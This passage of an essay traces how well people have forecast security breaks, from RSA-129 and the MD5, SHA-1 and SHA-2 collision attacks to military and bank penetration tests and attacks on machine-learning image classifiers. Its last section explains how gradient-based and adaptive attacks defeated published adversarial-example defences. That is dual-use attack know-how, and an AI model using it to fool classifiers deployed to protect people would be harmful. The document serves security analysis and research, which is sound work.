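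A much better method was already known in 1978, when the RSA inventors' own paper used a formula for Richard Schroeppel's linear sieve, which takes about exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) steps to factor a number n. For RSA-129 that is 6 × 10^17 steps, or about 20 years at a billion steps a second. The formula omits a correction term, so this estimate is very rough, but it is far less than quadrillions of years.

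Rivest's estimate was for the best method then known, and for that method it may have been wrong by only a factor of ten. The mistake was to conclude that the message was safe forever. A defender can use the price of a known attack to estimate roughly when a system will fall at the latest, if computing gets cheaper as expected. The system may fall sooner if somebody finds a better attack. Nobody found one for DES that was cheaper in practice.

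Forecasts were much more accurate when the number to be factored was only slightly longer and the method stayed the same. Researchers used the work needed to factor a 116-digit number to predict that a 120-digit one would take 950 mips years, and it took 825. The same calculation gives 4,200 mips years for RSA-129, close to the actual effort.

Atkins and colleagues were more careful about the 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits) that many RSA users relied on in 1994. They wrote that it was probably better to avoid firm predictions, but concluded that an organisation with a few million dollars could factor one in a few months. They assumed about 5,000 processors and expected the attacker to use a newer method, the number field sieve. Another team factored a 512-bit number in 1999. According to the security researcher Richard Clayton, this took 5.2 months and used 292 machines, plus a Cray supercomputer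 for the last stage.

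## Forecasting the break of MD5 and SHA-1 from partial attacks, 1996 to 2020

The people who forecast that DES would be broken knew the whole attack and argued about how much it would cost. Cryptographers who studied hash functions in the 1990s had broken only parts of them and had to judge whether the rest would be broken too.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. To sign a message digitally, the signer signs its hash rather than the full message. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more messages than hashes, so a designer can only try to make them too hard to find. If an attacker finds a collision between a harmless message and a harmful one, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

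Anyone can look for a collision by hashing random messages until two hashes match. For a hash of n bits this takes about √(π/2) × 2^(n/2) attempts. The exponent is half of n because each new hash can match any earlier one. A collision should therefore take about 2.3 × 10^19 attempts for MD5, which has 128-bit hashes, and 1.5 × 10^24 for SHA-1, which has 160-bit hashes. Cryptographers consider a function broken in theory once somebody describes a faster method, even if it needs too much computation for anyone to run.

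### MD5, from a warning to a weapon

Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. MD5 splits the message into blocks of 512 bits. A compression function combines each block with the current state to produce the next state. The first state is a fixed constant, and the last is the hash.

In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found two different blocks that gave the same output from MD5's compression function. He had chosen the starting state, whereas a real attacker must use MD5's fixed one, so this was not a collision of MD5 itself. He wrote that the result did not yet threaten practical uses of MD5 but came rather close, and he advised people to stop building it into new signature schemes. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of MD5 designer Ron Rivest's company, gave similar advice later that year.

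Dobbertin set no date, so his warning could not have been proved wrong, but it was still a good one. In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced collisions of the full MD5, and a volunteer project that had been looking for one by brute force ended its search. Wang's team used new techniques rather than extending Dobbertin's attack. His partial attack was therefore evidence that MD5 was weak, but it did not show how MD5 would be broken.

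Wang's collisions were awkward to exploit because the two messages had to begin identically and then differed only in a few random-looking bits. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, and his colleagues removed this limit with the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. In December 2008 a team that included Stevens used one against the certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. The team prepared two certificates with the same hash, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. An authority that still relied on MD5 signed the first, and the team copied the signature onto the second. They could then have impersonated any secure website, but they had given the second certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.

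The first known software to do real damage this way was Flame, an espionage program that researchers found on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It carried a forged Microsoft signature and spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers, whom researchers have linked to a government, used a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that differed from the published one. As with DES, the public record may therefore date a break later than it actually happened.

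Dobbertin's warning came eight years before the first public collision, twelve years before the forged certificate authority and sixteen years before the discovery of Flame. Many users of MD5 did not replace it, although they had plenty of time to do so.

### How the attack on SHA-1 grew

The NSA designed SHA-1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the renamed bureau that had standardised DES, published it in 1995. SHA-1's compression function expands the sixteen 32-bit words of a block into 80 words and mixes one into the state in each of 80 steps.

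An attacker wants two blocks whose differences have cancelled out by the last step. The basic tool is a local collision, in which the attacker introduces a small difference at one step and uses further differences to cancel it over the next five. Because the attacker chooses the message, they directly control the first sixteen steps and, with more effort, can influence about eight more. After that the differences have to cancel by chance, and every additional step makes this less likely.

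Cryptanalysts practise attacks on versions of an algorithm that have fewer steps. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons for this: a technique may later extend to the full algorithm, and working on the easier problem helps researchers estimate the full algorithm's strength.

In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack on all 80 steps that needed 2^69 SHA-1 operations, about 2,500 times fewer than brute force but still far too many to carry out. Over the next few years other teams found actual collisions for versions with fewer steps, which took 2^35 operations for 64 steps, 2^44 for 70, 2^50.7 for 73 and 2^57.7 for 75. A straight line fitted to those exponents gives roughly 2^66 for the full 80 steps, about six times the work that the first collision eventually took. That would have been a decent forecast, but nobody needed it, because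 Stevens had meanwhile designed an attack on the full function that he estimated would take 2^60 or 2^61 operations.

### Walker's calculation

Once a complete attack on SHA-1 existed on paper, the open question, as with DES, was when somebody could afford to carry it out. Jesse Walker of Intel estimated this in 2012 on a mailing list about hash functions, and Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* reprinted the calculation that October. Walker rounded nearly everything to a power of two, so he could multiply by adding exponents.

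| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cycles for one SHA-1 operation | | 2^14 |
| SHA-1 operations in Stevens's attack | | 2^60 |
| Cycles for one collision | 2^14 × 2^60 | 2^74 |
| Cycles per second on one processor core | | 2^31 |
| Cycles per second on a server with four eight-core processors | 2^31 × 2^3 × 2^2 | 2^36 |
| Seconds in a year | | 2^25 |
| Cycles in one server-year | 2^36 × 2^25 | 2^61 |
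| Server-years for one collision in 2012 | 2^74 ÷ 2^61 | 2^13, or 8,192 |

Amazon was renting servers for about $0.04 an hour, or $350 a year. Walker assumed that this price would stay the same while computing power doubled every eighteen months.

| Year | Doublings since 2012 | Server-years | Cost of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 8,192 | $2.77 million |
| 2015 | 2 | 2,048 | $700,000 |
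| 2018 | 4 | 512 | $173,000 |
| 2021 | 6 | 128 | $43,000 |

He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021. He added that graphics processors, custom chips or better cryptanalysis would bring those dates forward.

Because Walker had shown every step, readers of Schneier's blog could check his inputs, and they found two mistakes. One reader pointed out that a current Intel processor needed 4.6 cycles per byte, or about 2^8 cycles for a 64-byte block, rather than Walker's 2^14. This error made the attack look about 56 times too expensive. Another noticed that the machine Amazon rented for $0.04 an hour was about a tenth as powerful as Walker's server, which made the attack look ten times too cheap. With both errors corrected, the estimated price falls to about $500,000 in 2012 and $125,000 in 2015. Walker joined the discussion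 and invited corrections.

Others guessed. A commenter called eerms bet that SHA-1 would be broken within a year, probably by a government, but no break became public in that time. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012) predicted that a sudden breakthrough would probably overtake the gradual decline in price that Walker projected. Stevens was more measured. According to *Security guru Schneier* (2012), a news item from CWI, the research institute where Stevens worked, he told the Dutch press that a refined analysis might put the cost significantly lower.

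### What the collisions cost

In October 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found a collision in SHA-1's compression function from starting states they had chosen, a result much like Dobbertin's on MD5. Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away* reports that this took about ten days on 64 graphics processors, or about $2,000 of rented time. From this they projected that a collision of the full function would cost $75,000 to $120,000. Walker's figure for 2015 was six to nine times higher, and his figure for 2018 was still well above theirs.

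Schneier told Threatpost that the old estimate had allowed for faster computers but not for improvements in the attack, which were "not predictable". The estimate therefore overstated the difficulty of the attack, as the RSA-129 estimate had, because a new method is only worth using if it takes less work than the old one.

In this case, though, unpredictable cryptanalysis explains less of the gap than Schneier implied. The three researchers based their projection on Stevens's attack, which by then required 2^61 operations, slightly more than Walker had assumed. But graphics processors had made each operation cheaper, as Walker had warned they might, and his own inputs had been too pessimistic.

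In February 2017, a team at CWI and Google produced the first public SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with the same hash but different contents. The attack took 2^63.1 operations, over eight times Walker's 2^60, because Stevens's estimate for his attack left out the losses from running it on graphics processors and across several data centres. The 2015 projection was 49 to 78 days on 512 graphics processors, or 69 to 109 graphics-processor years. The team used about 100 graphics-processor years, plus 6,500 years on ordinary processors.

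Walker's dates were fairly accurate even though his inputs were far off, because his errors partly cancelled. He overstated the cost of each operation and understated how many the attack would need. A large company and a research institute produced a collision a year before he thought criminals could afford one. They did it by combining many known techniques with a great deal of engineering, without the breakthrough described in the technology magazine.

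Schneier's point fits the next three years better. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Peyrin announced a chosen-prefix collision of SHA-1, the kind that had made the forged MD5 certificates possible, and used it to create two encryption keys that belonged to different people but could share a signature. They had spent about $75,000 on rented graphics processors and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. Their improved cryptanalysis also cut the work for an ordinary collision by a factor of about eleven, which lowered its cost to about $11,000, compared with the $43,000 Walker had forecast for 2021.

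The forecasts also changed what people did. When the 2015 estimate appeared, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers was about to vote on a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2016. Its members dropped the proposal almost at once.

### SHA-2, the break that has not come

The same attacks led people to expect a break of SHA-2, which has not happened. NIST published the SHA-2 family in 2001. Its main members are SHA-256, with 64 steps, and SHA-512, with 80. By 2007 cryptanalysts had found collisions in three older relatives, MD4, MD5 and SHA-0, and had described the faster attack on SHA-1. Anyone who used this record as a base rate would have concluded that SHA-2 was very likely to be broken too.

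After the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, many people feared that SHA-2 would be broken too. *Maybe Skip SHA-3* (2017), a post on cryptographer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, recalls "something of a crisis of faith" about whether anyone knew how to build hash functions. Schneier recalled in *SHA-3 to Be Announced* (2012) that in 2006 it had looked as if the world would soon need a new hash function. NIST responded with a public competition to design SHA-3. Hofman wrote in *And the SHA-3 title goes to .....Keccak* (2012) that the agency had thought SHA-2 was likely to be broken as well.

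NIST argued more cautiously that a new hash function was needed because SHA-1 had suffered serious attacks and SHA-2 had a similar design. In its call for entries in the Federal Register (2007), NIST conceded that there was "no specific reason" to think a practical attack on SHA-2 was imminent, but warned that a collision could be catastrophic for digital signatures. That risk is a reason to have a backup whether or not SHA-2 is ever broken.

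NIST received sixty-four designs and chose Keccak in October 2012. Schneier had helped design Skein, one of the five finalists, but had hoped that NIST would choose no winner, because SHA-512 was "still looking good". He was less sure why it remained unbroken. He told Dark Reading, for its article *NIST's Hash Algorithm Refresh Possibly Premature*, "I don't know if we have tried hard enough to break SHA-512."

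The fear that SHA-2 would also be broken had no deadline, so strictly speaking nothing has refuted it, but people who expected in 2006 to need a replacement soon were wrong. They had weaker evidence than there had been against MD5 and SHA-1. Dobbertin had broken a component of MD5 itself, and Wang had an attack on the whole of SHA-1. The evidence against SHA-2 was only the failure of its relatives and some attacks on much shorter versions of it.

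SHA-2's resemblance to SHA-1 also misled people about how far the attacks would carry over. SHA-1 expands its message words by a linear rule, so an attacker can calculate exactly where each difference will reappear. SHA-2's rule includes additions with carries, so a difference can spread in many ways. In 2008 Indesteege, Mendel and colleagues published collisions for 24 of the 64 steps of SHA-256. Another team described an attack on 31 steps in 2013, and the record stayed there for more than a decade. The first actual 31-step collision came in 2024 and took 1.2 hours to compute. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes the result as still far from threatening the full function.

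Progress then resumed abruptly. Cryptanalysts had been constructing the local collisions for SHA-2 by hand, and getting past 31 steps required new ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, automated the search and in February gained six steps at once, though only on paper. In May, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, reported the first practical attacks on 35 steps. In June came Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, with these costs for SHA-256:

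- 36 steps take 2^58.1 operations, about a thirty-second of the work behind the 2017 SHA-1 collision, so somebody could carry out this attack.
- 38 steps take 2^104.3 operations, about 2.5 trillion times the work of the SHA-1 collision.
- 39 steps are out of reach for the method, which works at that length only against SHA-512, at 2^178 operations.

Two extra steps multiplied the work by about 80 trillion, and the attack is still 26 steps short of the full function. Extrapolating from either period of recent history looks unreliable. Someone using the years 2013 to 2025 would have predicted no progress in 2026, while someone using the first half of 2026 would expect the full function to be broken within a couple of years.

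Finding a preimage, a message that produces a given hash, is harder than finding a collision. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (November 2026) shows that finding one in practice still requires shortening SHA-256 to 20 steps or fewer.

Some users have started to pay attention to the shrinking margin. On 24 November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, recommended Keccak-256 over SHA-256 for the network's future signatures. Head Topics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security* reports the comparison behind this choice, which is that the best collision attacks reach 38 of 64 rounds of SHA-256 but only 5 of 24 rounds of Keccak. These fractions are a rough guide because the two functions' rounds are not equivalent. Still, the SHA-3 competition has given Ethereum an alternative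 to SHA-2 that cryptographers have studied for well over a decade.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they urged people to move faster to the post-quantum standards. Those standards mainly replace public-key systems such as RSA, so SHA-2 is probably not affected, though the companies have not ruled out a weakness in it. No public attack works against the full SHA-256 or SHA-512.

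## Penetration tests of working systems, 1997 to 2026

Unlike cryptanalysts, who attack a published algorithm, a penetration team attacks a working organisation, with its passwords, outdated software and busy staff. The team usually starts without knowing which of these will let it in, so if it expects to succeed, it is predicting a break without knowing how it will happen. Governments and regulators have collected the results of many such tests since 1997, and one would look there for the base rate that the security reply needs.

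### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997 the American military held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 to find out what an enemy could do to it through computer networks. A red team from the NSA played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that published some of the records. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* reports that the attacks on power grids and emergency telephone services in eight cities were a tabletop game, but that the team really did attack US Pacific Command, and within four days had broken into its computers and taken control of them.

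The team used only equipment and software that anyone could buy, according to SC Magazine's summary of a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, and many of the systems it compromised had very simple passwords or none.

Little else about the exercise is public. Nobody has published a list of the computers the team failed to enter, so no success rate can be calculated for Eligible Receiver. In February 1998 the Pentagon discovered a series of real break-ins, which it named Solar Sunrise, and investigators traced them to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the exercise's findings, including that the military had no effective system for warning of an attack.

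The Department of Defense's declassified summary *Eligible Receiver 97-1* proposed that regional commands use red teams in their own exercises. Congress required a programme of such tests starting in 2003.

### American weapon systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined reports on weapon systems that military teams tested between 2012 and 2017. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), concludes that nearly all the programmes tested had vulnerabilities that could stop a weapon from doing its job. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its target. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill.

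That was usually enough to get in. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

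Defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another briefly disabled its target by rebooting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the team, but the operators had learned to ignore the alarm because it was always red.

Some of the tests hardly count as predicting a break without knowing of an attack. One team took control of a system through flaws that an earlier test had reported, because the programme had fixed only one of the twenty. The auditors also describe a system that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

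Programme officials objected that the testers received more information and access than a real enemy would have. The test organisations and the NSA replied that a real enemy has far more time and money, and that the extra access makes up for some of the difference. Both points are reasonable. A team that starts with the design documents and breaks into a system within a week has shown that a well-informed attacker can do so, but not how long an outsider would need to learn as much.

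"Nearly all" is not a number that a forecaster can use. The Pentagon's test office, known as DOT&E after its director's title (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), publishes actual counts. It rates whether a system is survivable, meaning roughly that the system and its crew can withstand an attack and carry on with their mission. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives these results:

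| Financial years | Systems rated | Rated survivable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2024 | 132 | 40 | 30% |
| 2025 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

In 2025, the office rated four of the other six systems not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. The ratings also cover missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, so they only roughly indicate how red teams fared.

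Even so, they allow a small test of a forecast. The earlier rate implied that three or four of the 12 systems in 2025 would be survivable, and six were. If the true rate had stayed at 30%, the chance of six or more would have been about 12%, so the forecast was somewhat too pessimistic but not clearly wrong. One year's results also can't show that weapons have become more secure.

The same office runs the tests of military commands that grew out of the exercises of the 1990s. Its red teams took part in more than 70 assessment events in the 2025 financial year. Some campaigns ran for a long time across several commands, and nine missions tested whether someone who physically entered a building could then get into its networks. The results for individual commands are classified. The public summaries for earlier years also give more information about how many tests took place than about how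 many the attackers won. According to DOT&E, the 2018 summary draws on more than 50 assessments and nearly 70 tests of equipment. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 reports nearly 40 assessments and more than 60 tests of equipment.

DOT&E does publish a trend, and it has reported much the same one twice. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) describes the office's finding for 2018 that red teams were having more difficulty breaching networks, though the office thought enemies were improving at least as fast. In 2025 the teams again found it harder to gain access and to keep it. In its summary for 2022, the office wrote that years of assessments supported the assumption that enemies were already inside the Pentagon's networks. These findings are compatible, since a good team can still usually enter a network that has become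 harder to enter.

### Civilian agencies and banks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests American public bodies and companies that ask it to. In a typical two-week test, the team spends one week attacking from the internet and the other working from inside the organisation's network.

The newest published figures cover the 2023 financial year. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) counts 145 assessments, while the announcement by CISA (2024) counts 143. The results list a "success rate" for each technique. The rates for all the techniques for getting into a network add up to 100%, which separate success rates would have no reason to do, so they must be shares of the successful entries. The largest shares are 41% for using valid accounts and 26% for sending a link in a deceptive email. These figures don't provide a base rate for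 break-ins, because they don't show how many of the organisations kept the team out.

The results still show how testers got in. Only about one entry in twenty came from exploiting a flaw in a website or another system open to the internet. Someone predicting a break-in therefore needs to know less about undiscovered software flaws than about how carelessly people handle passwords. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page says the sample is too small to represent American organisations in general. A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the organisations tested are volunteers.

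Banks face longer and more realistic tests. In Britain, regulators run a scheme called CBEST, in which testers attack the live systems of important financial firms while imitating particular enemies, such as foreign states, criminal groups or a disloyal employee. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. A tactic can be as small as finding a password in a shared spreadsheet or persuading a helpdesk that the caller is a member of staff. Testers therefore had many successes along the way, but the count does not measure how often they reached their final goal.

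The European Union's equivalent is TIBER-EU, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes as a standard for realistic red team tests on live production systems. Financial firms had taken part voluntarily since 2019, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires firms selected by regulators to undergo such tests. These firms must be tested at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack each time, according to *DORA TLPT*, an unofficial guide to the law.

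These tests come close to meeting the conditions for a testable forecast. The target, the attacker and the period are fixed in advance. So is the measure of success, because the European Commission's rules require the testers to aim for "flags", which are specific objectives in the systems behind a bank's critical functions. The rules also cover extra help. A few people at the bank know about the test, and they may give attackers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a password or a foothold on an internal machine. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance calls for the testers to report every leg-up and the attack paths that failed. The ECB's *Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) adds the flags they did not capture.

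Regulators who hold these reports could therefore calculate how often a competent team reaches its goal within 12 weeks, with and without help. They have instead published lessons for banks, understandably, since the schemes exist mainly to help banks learn.

### Unknown vulnerabilities as a population

When testers do rely on a software flaw, a defender cannot name it in advance, but researchers can measure the properties of such flaws as a group. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A private group of exploit developers, called BUSBY in the study, gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. About 40% of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public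 when the study appeared.

Ablon and Bogart treated the vulnerabilities rather as an actuary treats lives. A vulnerability's life began when the group found it and ended when it became public. They found that:

- the average life was 6.9 years
- a quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years
- no feature that they examined, such as the type of flaw or the kind of software, reliably predicted a long or a short life
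- in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile
- the developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit.

The third result is especially relevant here. Even someone who could see every vulnerability in the collection could not have said which would last, yet the average would have been a reasonable guide to the whole stockpile. At 5.7% a year, an agency with ten such exploits would lose one roughly every two years. (The rate and the average life come from separate calculations and should not be combined. If 5.7% held throughout a vulnerability's life, the average would be about 17 years.)

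The rate of rediscovery depends on whose vulnerabilities one counts. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from bugs reported in browsers and other popular software that 15–20% of vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered within a year. BUSBY's flaws may have been harder to find, and RAND's figure would not include duplicates that other people kept secret.

At either rate, most flaws that a skilled group finds and keeps to itself will still work a year later. A defender who uses the same widespread software can sensibly assume that somebody already has a way in. But the data cover only successful searches. They show how long an undisclosed flaw lasts after somebody finds it, but not how many systems contain one or how often BUSBY searched a product and found nothing.

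### A helicopter that the red team could not take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system designed to have no such way in. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and tried to build vehicles that a hacker could not take over, including a small quadcopter and Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, red teams took over the vehicles' original software without much trouble.

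The engineers then rebuilt the most important parts around seL4, the small operating-system core that Böhme used as an example. It keeps programs in separate compartments and lets them communicate only through channels the designers have permitted. In 2009 researchers in Australia had completed a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires, and a later proof showed that a program in one compartment cannot change another's data without permission. Little Bird could therefore run ordinary Linux, with its undiscovered flaws, to handle its camera, because an attacker who took over the camera software should still be unable to reach the flight controls.

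In 2016, *Quanta Magazine* described the test of this claim. In the summer of 2015, a red team had six weeks with the helicopter and much more access than a real attacker could expect. DARPA let the team start with full control of the compartment that ran the camera, but the team could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

The engineers repeated the demonstration during a flight in Arizona in February 2017, as Gerwin Klein and colleagues recount in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). Hostile software attacked the mission computer from the camera and from a USB stick supposedly plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

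A confident forecast for Little Bird based on GAO's "nearly all" would have been wrong, because the base rate from ordinary systems doesn't carry over to one built on different principles. The weapons in GAO's report were large systems whose makers had mostly added security late, whereas seL4 is small enough for people to prove it correct and is close to the mechanism that Anderson asked for in 1972.

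The result shows only that a single red team failed, in six weeks, to get from the camera to the flight controls through software. A foreign state with several years would be a stronger opponent. The proofs also do not cover false satellite-navigation signals, radio jamming or processor flaws such as Spectre.

### Why "the testers always get in" overstates the evidence

Good red teams sometimes fail, although security professionals often say that they always get in. Little Bird is one example, and the weapon that kept out remote attackers is another. There are probably many more, because several biases in the record make successful break-ins look more common than they are.

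One of them is the choice of targets. DOT&E oversees weapons that are expensive, important or of interest to Congress, which tend to be large and complicated. CISA tests organisations that ask to be tested. GAO warned that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones. Regulators could correct this bias by testing every organisation of a given kind or a random sample of them. The European law partly does this by making the tests compulsory, although regulators still select the firms.

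Publication can distort the picture even more. Suppose that red teams win 50 of 100 tests, and that 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures become public. Readers will hear of 45 successes and 5 failures, and conclude that red teams win 90% of the time. A team that fails has little to present at a conference, and clients rarely publicize a test in which nothing happened. But owners also have good reason to hide an embarrassing defeat, and Karger and Schell complained in the 1970s that managers did so. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A straightforward remedy would be for a regulator to register each test before it starts and later publish the totals without naming anyone.

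The rules of a test often give the testers an advantage, such as access to the internal network, that real intruders would have to gain for themselves. According to CISA's account of its January 2023 test of a healthcare organisation, the team spent a week attacking from outside and found no easy way in, and its phishing emails also failed. During a week inside the network, the team found several ways to compromise the organisation. A summary that said only "the testers got in" would be accurate only for the week inside.

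Testers can correct for this by scoring the stages separately and recording any help, as the European rules require. Banning help would be a mistake, because help lets a short test examine defences that a patient attacker would eventually reach. It also makes a red team's failure more informative. The result for Little Bird is impressive largely because the red team started inside.

Some restrictions on testers make attackers look weaker than they are. Real attackers are not limited to 41 hours. They may attack a contractor's network, which was off limits in one of the tests GAO studied, or plant a counterfeit part, which none of those tests covered. DOT&E warned in its 2019 summary that its red teams were falling further behind hostile states' abilities. Longer tests and better-funded teams would reduce this bias, but no test can show what an attacker much stronger than the testers would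 do.

The hardest bias to correct is that penetration tests show whether attackers can get in but rarely whether they could do lasting damage. A red team that reaches a bank's payment system takes a screenshot and stops. It isn't allowed to empty the accounts and block the bank's recovery, so the test ends just when a real defender would begin to disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police. GAO mentions one weapon whose operators needed outside help to restore it after a test. Engineers can rehearse some of the recovery on copies of a system, but a copy has no customers, courts or rival banks. The records are good evidence that competent attackers can often enter large, ordinary systems, but they contain very little about how often those attackers could keep control while defenders tried to take it back.

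## Defences for machine learning models, 2013 to 2026

Penetration testers rarely publish how often they fail. Machine learning research provides a better count, because several teams since 2017 have attacked batches of published defences and reported the result for each one.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that they could make neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, return wrong labels by altering pictures so slightly that people would hardly notice. Such an altered picture is an adversarial example. If C(x) is the label that the model gives to a picture x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

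C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, with ε = 0.031, so the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the image that people could not see, the model was 99% confident that it showed guacamole. Carlini conceded that nobody will profit from this attack, but the problem interests researchers because it is a very simple test of whether a model can be reliable when somebody is trying to make it fail.

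Finding a suitable δ is usually easy for anyone with a copy of the model. Researchers normally assume that the attacker has one, much as Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would learn how a cipher worked. During training, a computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which the error changes most steeply, and uses it to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the error shrinks. An attacker leaves those numbers alone, calculates the gradient for the picture instead, and repeatedly makes small changes to the picture that increase the error. High accuracy on ordinary pictures gives no protection. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce a model with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

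### Why a new defence looks stronger than it is

By 2017 some researchers had stopped trying to label adversarial examples correctly and were trying only to detect them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Six of the detectors were much weaker than people had believed, even against a general-purpose attack that was not designed to evade them.

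Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying a particular defence, broke the others. One detector was a model trained to put adversarial examples in their own category. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about the detector and had aimed at the undefended model. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at the defended model, they succeeded every time and had to change the digits only about 10% more. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences did not solve the problem either.

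A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence spoiled the attacker's sense of direction but left the adversarial examples in place. This can happen in several ways:

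- The defence turns a smooth slope into a staircase. A staircase is flat almost everywhere, so no direction looks better than any other.
- The defence alters each picture at random, so the gradient points somewhere different every time the attacker calculates it.
- The defence passes the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes uselessly large.

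One defence rewrote the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported that a model using it labelled 50% of pictures correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the stepped encoding with a smooth function when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero. Another team resized pictures at random and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested. The team called a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and again reduced accuracy to zero.

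They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two performed as their designers had claimed. The better of these was adversarial training, in which designers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, far below the 95% that an undefended model achieves on unaltered pictures.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list does not catch every case.

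*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen of the recent defences they attacked, which came from three leading conferences. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack built against a different defence, so it was not tailored to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers', but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

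A designer with a set of known attacks will naturally adjust the defence until those attacks fail. Their failure is then little evidence that the finished defence would withstand an attack designed specifically against it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the usual practice of testing a model on data it did not see in training.

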